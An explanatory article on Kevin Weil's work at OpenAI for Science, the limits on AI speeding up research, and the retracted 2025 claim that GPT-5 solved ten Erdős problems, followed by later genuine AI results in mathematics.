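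Weil replied that a model should be a sparring partner, not an oracle. He quoted a former mathematics professor at OpenAI who said he was wrong 90% of the time when bouncing ideas off colleagues. OpenAI was also trying to make its models less confident, so that they offered "something to consider" instead of "the answer". That seems sensible, but a tentative tone doesn't make a model better at noticing its mistakes. Gowers's experience suggests precise questions help more. When he proposed specific constructions, GPT-5 Pro always said first that it liked the idea, but it refuted them within seconds.

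Nikita Zhivotovskiy, a statistician at Berkeley, found the models useful and contributed a case study in which GPT-5 connected his work on geometry and density estimation to a different branch of optimisation. But he had seen them produce very few fresh ideas that would deserve a paper of their own. He thought they mostly combined existing results, sometimes incorrectly. Weil largely accepted this description but said that it was enough, because a model also speeds up science when it stops people from spending time on a problem that somebody has already solved.

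Andy Cooper, a chemist at the University of Liverpool who works on automated laboratories, had not found that language models were fundamentally changing how scientists work. He thought they might first be useful for directing robots. Weil's general answer was that the change was just beginning and that robotic labs were part of it.

### The work that AI cannot shorten

Cooper's objection leads to the biggest difficulty with the goal, which is arithmetic. Suppose AI can't shorten a fraction *f* of the time a research project takes, and makes the rest *s* times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*). Even if the rest takes no time, the factor can't exceed 1/*f*. A fivefold speed-up is therefore impossible if AI can't shorten more than a fifth of the original time. If the fixed part is a tenth, AI must make everything else nine times faster to reach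 a fivefold speed-up.

Drug development shows how hard this could be. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) puts the average time from identifying a drug's target to US approval at 10 to 15 years. Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026) includes an estimate that AI tools could cut the clinical phases by more than 20%. If AI made the first six years of a hypothetical 12-year project instantaneous and cut the remaining six years of clinical trials by 20%, the project would still take 4.8 years. That would be 2.5 times as fast, which is half the speedup Weil wants.

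There are ways around this limit, because Weil's goal is about the output of science as a whole. Researchers with better tools could run more projects at once and choose better ones. Only one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials wins approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). If AI helped companies pick better candidates and two in ten succeeded, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs without any trial getting shorter. But more projects need more laboratories, patients and money, and some discoveries have to wait for others. Five years looks far too short for medicine, but much less so for fields where the work is mostly thinking.

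### OpenAI for Science and Prism

Weil launched the unit on 2 September 2025 to build "the next great scientific instrument". He planned to hire a small group of leading academics who were enthusiastic about AI and good at explaining science, and to pair them with AI researchers. He also began training as an AI researcher under Bubeck.

The unit's main product was Prism, a free writing tool that OpenAI released on 27 January 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Prism* (2026) describes it as an online editor for LaTeX, the language in which many scientists write papers with equations. GPT-5.2 worked inside the document and could revise text, find references and turn a photographed equation into code. OpenAI built Prism from Crixet, an existing editor it had bought. Prism addressed the tedium of writing papers, though writing rarely delays a discovery.

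Prism lasted less than three months as a separate product. On 17 April OpenAI said it was closing the tool, moving its team of about ten to Codex and spreading the unit's other staff across the company, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Executive Kevin Weil Is Leaving the Company*. Weil announced the same day that he was leaving. The day before, OpenAI had released GPT-Rosalind, a series of models for the life sciences.

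The reasons seem to have been commercial. OpenAI was concentrating on coding and business customers as it prepared to go public, and it shut down its video app, Sora. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* reported that the company expected to lose $14 billion that year. OpenAI said it was still committed to accelerating science. The break-up is therefore weak evidence about whether AI can speed up science, but it suggests that OpenAI's leaders did not see a separate science unit as a priority.

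### Warp Sciences

Weil's next company, Warp Sciences, works on a part of research that language models alone can't speed up. Stanciuc reported that investors valued it at $865 million, including the money it had just raised. Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round, and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, also invested.

Warp wants to use a fully automated American laboratory to make variants of promising drug molecules that others have discovered. Chemists often make hundreds or thousands of variants of a molecule to improve its effect and reduce side effects. American drug companies have long sent this work to Chinese firms, above all WuXi AppTec, because they are cheaper and faster. At launch, Warp had about 20 staff and had bought AI chips and some robotic arms. Its chemists will wear cameras and pressure-measuring gloves during experiments to gather training data for Warp's own models.

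Weil told Bloomberg in October 2026 that frontier models were "not yet changing the world" in this area the way they were in software engineering and mathematics. He said the field depends much more on experiments, and models need to see the data. In March, he had told Accelerate Science Now that he would challenge anyone to name a field of science that wasn't ripe for acceleration by AI. The two statements are compatible, since a field can be ripe for a change that hasn't happened yet, but the October statement is much more cautious. Weil also has a commercial interest in the October statement, because Warp sells a way to close the gap he described.

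### Was 2026 for science what 2025 was for software?

In the November podcast, Weil expected "profound changes" within 12 months in mathematics, theoretical physics and computer science, but thought the life and physical sciences would only begin to change in that time. The following January, he predicted more modestly that by the end of the year a scientist who wasn't using AI heavily would be missing a chance to think better and faster.

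Weil was right about mathematics, but too cautious about how far the models would get. In January the mathematician Terence Tao estimated that AI could solve only 1 to 2% of open problems with minimal human help. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and AI has since solved other famous problems. Zhivotovskiy's complaint about a lack of fresh ideas no longer holds for mathematics, and neither does Weil's remark that models weren't ready for a groundbreaking discovery.

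Theoretical physics probably comes next, because much of it consists of calculations like Lupsasca's and Scherrer's. Weil said in March that models were regularly solving open problems in the field too. But the published cases come mostly from OpenAI and its collaborators, so it is harder to say how far the change has spread among physicists generally.

Biology fits the cautious half of his forecast. Robots run some experiments, OpenAI has a model for biology, and researchers use AI to analyse data and plan their work. But a drug designed in 2026 could not have completed clinical trials that year, so any effect on medicine is still to come.

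Weil acknowledged in October that experimental chemistry had not had the kind of year that software engineering had in 2025. The models' knowledge of chemistry wasn't the obstacle. OpenAI cites a 2025 test of more than 2,700 questions on which the leading models beat human chemists on average, although they failed some basic tasks.

The forecast about ordinary use is harder to judge. At the start of 2026 about 1.3 million people a week used ChatGPT for advanced science or mathematics, and the number of messages they sent had grown by 47% over the previous year. Roughly 8 million people, or about 0.1% of the world's population, are scientists. Even if all those users had been scientists, they would have made up about one in six of the world's total, and many were students or engineers. Some scientists used other companies' models, and the share has surely risen since, but AI use was less widespread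 in science than in software.

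## The retracted claim about GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

In October 2025 Weil wrongly claimed in a post that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems in mathematics. Other people had solved all ten long before, and GPT-5 had found their papers. Weil soon deleted the post, but it remains the best-known mistake of his time at OpenAI.

### What "open" means

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, published more than 1,500 papers and posed thousands of questions, often with a cash prize for the first solution. They range from central problems in their fields to minor curiosities. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them in early 2023 because he found it hard to track which ones people had solved. He put the list on a website, which became the standard catalogue.

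At the end of October 2025 the site had 1,105 problems, 685 of them listed as open. That label means only that Bloom doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. In a disclaimer on the site, Bloom warns that such a paper may exist and asks people to search for one before they put much effort into a problem. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, spent time on one of the problems as a graduate student and recommended it to other students, then found that somebody had already solved it in a paper with the uninformative title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

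### How a literature search became a breakthrough

According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, the episode began one evening in October, when Sawhney was browsing Bloom's site and thought Problem 339 looked too easy to be unsolved. Erdős and a co-author had posed it in a 100-page paper that about 700 later works cite, so checking them all by hand would have taken a very long time. Sawhney gave ChatGPT a screenshot of the problem, and it found a published solution on the first try.

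Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher who was training Weil in AI research, described this accurately on X on 11 or 12 October. He wrote that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search" and had "solved" (his quotation marks) the problem by realising that someone had solved it 20 years earlier.

Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then ran the same search on every problem listed as open. eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) quotes the posts that followed. Sellke reported that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open", with "significant partial progress" on eleven others. Weil then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. He added that it had "made progress" on eleven more, and that all of them had been "open for decades".

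Weil's most important change to Sellke's wording was replacing "listed as open" with "previously unsolved". A website did list the problems as open, but they had already been solved, so Weil's description was false. "Found solutions" could have meant finding them in published papers, but because Weil called the problems unsolved, readers naturally concluded that GPT-5 had worked out the solutions itself. "Made progress" likewise gave GPT-5 credit for progress it had found in other people's papers.

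The description "open for decades" was also wrong. Erdős and two co-authors published Problem 1043 in 1958, and Christian Pommerenke's solution appeared only three years later, in 1961.

Bloom replied that Weil's post was "a dramatic misrepresentation". He wrote that GPT-5 had "found references, which solved these problems, that I personally was unaware of". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote "Hoisted by their own GPTards", a pun on "hoist by their own petard". Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that by Monday 20 October Weil had deleted his post and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim had apologised.

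### Hype or misunderstanding?

Weil acknowledged the error and said he had misunderstood Sellke's post, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down*.

Weil said that he had misread a colleague. Bubeck gave a different explanation, although some accounts conflate the two. He had also promoted the ten results, in a post on Friday 17 October that about 100,000 people saw. He deleted it the next day and said that readers had misunderstood him. In *Erdosgate*, Marcus quotes a longer statement in which Bubeck regretted the "unnecessary confusion" and said his earlier use of "solved" had been tongue-in-cheek.

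Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of OpenAI, did not believe Bubeck and saw the episode as part of a pattern of overselling that went back to a 2019 claim about a robot and a Rubik's cube. The Decoder thought Bubeck's wording especially hard to excuse because he knew what GPT-5 had done and still used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions". Bubeck's first post counts in his favour, since someone who wanted to hide the literature search would be unlikely to have announced it a week earlier. But the later post was still ambiguous, and most people who saw it had probably not seen the first.

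Weil's defence is more believable. Anyone who doesn't know how Bloom's site works could easily misread "listed as open", and Weil's post reads like a careless paraphrase of Sellke's, with the same two numbers in the same order. Lying would also have been foolish, because Bloom could expose the lie at once.

But even if Weil honestly misunderstood, he can still be faulted for hype. Ten solutions to decades-old problems would have been by far the most important result his new unit had to report, and he could have checked by asking Sellke, who worked at the same company. Bubeck had also explained the method publicly days before. This was Weil's second such mistake in about six weeks, after the launch post in which he had presented GPT-5's partial rediscovery of a known bound as an improvement on it. He probably didn't mean to deceive anyone, but he seems to have been too ready to believe good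 news about his own product, and he had a large audience and a commercial interest in the result.

### What GPT-5 had done

GPT-5 had supplied references to the papers, but people at OpenAI described the results badly. Some critics were then too harsh on the model. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that it had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own".

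The search was also harder than that description suggests. Problem 1043 concerns a polynomial with leading coefficient 1 and the region of the complex plane where its absolute value is at most 1. Erdős and his co-authors asked whether that region always casts a shadow no longer than 2 in some direction. Pommerenke found a region whose shadow is longer than 2.386 in every direction, so the answer is no. He gave this result in a side comment between two theorems, which even the published review of his paper overlooked, and most of the argument was in an earlier paper in German. GPT-5 found both papers and translated the proofs so that Sawhney and Sellke could check them.

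In another case the solution followed from a more general theorem in a 1984 paper that mentioned neither Erdős nor his problem. For one of the partial results, GPT-5 found a theorem about a slightly different question and added the short step connecting it to Erdős's problem. Bubeck and colleagues report that the references were generally accurate and that they saw no invented ones, although GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial progress. In the end they counted ten old solutions, ten cases of partial progress and one corrected misprint. The misprint probably accounts for the eleventh case in the posts.

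Finding a forgotten solution prevents wasted effort, as Weil argued, though it doesn't add a theorem to mathematics. Terence Tao thought such time-saving work was AI's most immediate use in mathematics, ahead of solving the hardest problems. Bloom himself called GPT-5's literature search "already useful and impressive enough". He and Tao soon began posting failed searches on the site as evidence that a problem really was open. Bubeck and colleagues say their search partly prompted this practice.

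GPT-5 also helped to solve Problem 848, which really was open but was not among Weil's ten. The problem is to find the largest possible set of whole numbers up to *N* such that *ab* + 1 is divisible by the square of a prime for every *a* and *b* in the set, including when *a* and *b* are the same number. The numbers that leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 25 form such a set, because *ab* + 1 is then always a multiple of 25. They make up 4% of all whole numbers, and the question was whether any such set could be larger when *N* is large.

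The cases where *a* equals *b* are enough to show that no set can contain more than about 10.5% of the numbers. GPT-5's idea was to use a single member of the set that doesn't fit the expected pattern to restrict all the others, which lowers the limit for such a set to about 5.5%. If that member is even, the limit falls to 3.8%, which is below 4%, so the set can't be the largest. Further cases completed the proof.

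The result was a real advance, but it covered only one problem and took a lot of human help. Sawhney based his prompt on ideas that people had posted on Bloom's site, and GPT-5 made many errors when it tried to finish the argument. Bubeck and colleagues describe GPT-5's contribution as a key step "sandwiched between two layers of human mathematics".

### The first problems that AI solved by itself

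Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two friends in their early twenties who had been giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2, were the next to announce a breakthrough too early. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a proof of Problem 333 and said he believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. GPT-5.2 had written a proof rather than just finding one, as in the October search, but the problem had already been settled, like Weil's ten. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time he had made it, and urged everyone to search the literature more carefully.

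He and Price succeeded less than two weeks later with Problem 728, which is about when certain numbers are divisible by others. They found a solution with GPT-5.2 Pro and used Aristotle, an AI system from the startup Harmonic, to produce a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first recognised case of an AI system autonomously solving an Erdős problem with no earlier solution in the literature. A forum member known for finding earlier solutions had looked for one and found none.

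Tao agreed that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", but he explained that the case was unusual. Erdős had stated the problem incorrectly, and people on the site had worked out what he meant only in the previous few months, so they had had little time to solve it. Similar results by similar methods already existed. The result was modest, but it was the kind Weil had wrongly claimed for GPT-5 less than three months before. He made the claim again that month, with better grounds, when he said in an interview that GPT-5.2 was solving problems no human had yet answered, according to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI CPO Kevin Weil on AI solving open math problems* (2026).

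In Google DeepMind's first large study, researchers counted new solutions separately from those already in the literature. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, used AI to filter 700 problems listed as open and human experts to evaluate the remaining candidates. They solved four problems and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so more than two-thirds of their successes came from existing literature. In May another DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems (about 2.5%) by itself, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. The team considered only problems that somebody had already written in formal logic.

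Until then, to Bloom's surprise, most new results had come from hobbyists and undergraduates with public models. Barreto and Price had another success with Problem 1196, about collections of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who had been unimpressed by earlier AI solutions, told Nature that this one was "reasonably interesting".

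People kept finding old papers with work comparable to AI's results. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) summarises a public record of AI work on the Erdős problems up to the end of June 2026. The record includes 57 problems on which AI had produced results largely by itself and nobody had found comparable work. For another 24, somebody found comparable work only after AI had produced its results.

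### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026, about a month after Weil left, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős made in 1946 and which is Problem 90 on Bloom's site. The question is how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number could grow only slightly faster than *n*, and most mathematicians agreed. The model found arrangements with more pairs than he had thought possible, using tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem.

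OpenAI published the proof with a paper in which nine leading mathematicians confirmed that it was correct, explained why it mattered and gave a simpler version. Timothy Gowers, whose reservations about GPT-5 had appeared in OpenAI's case studies six months earlier, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". Mathematicians improved on the result within weeks. Four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another well-known Erdős conjecture, about sums and products.

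OpenAI disclosed less about how the model had found the proof. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* points out that outsiders didn't know how often the company had rewritten the prompt, or whether it had specialised the model for the task. These are fair questions about how much the achievement reveals about the model, but they don't affect the proof. The article also reports that a mathematician later got the result from the public ChatGPT 5.5. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more advances by Astra, then unreleased, including solutions to three more Erdős problems.

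Weil's claim was therefore false of GPT-5 when he made it, but later models solved open Erdős problems, including one of the most famous, seven months after his post. Solving ten at once would still have been remarkable a year later. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a test that Bloom helped to write, gave five AI models 68 of the 652 problems then listed as open, chosen for their interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none. The average problem on the site is presumably easier, but the test gave every model the same problems and budget, which few earlier demonstrations had done.
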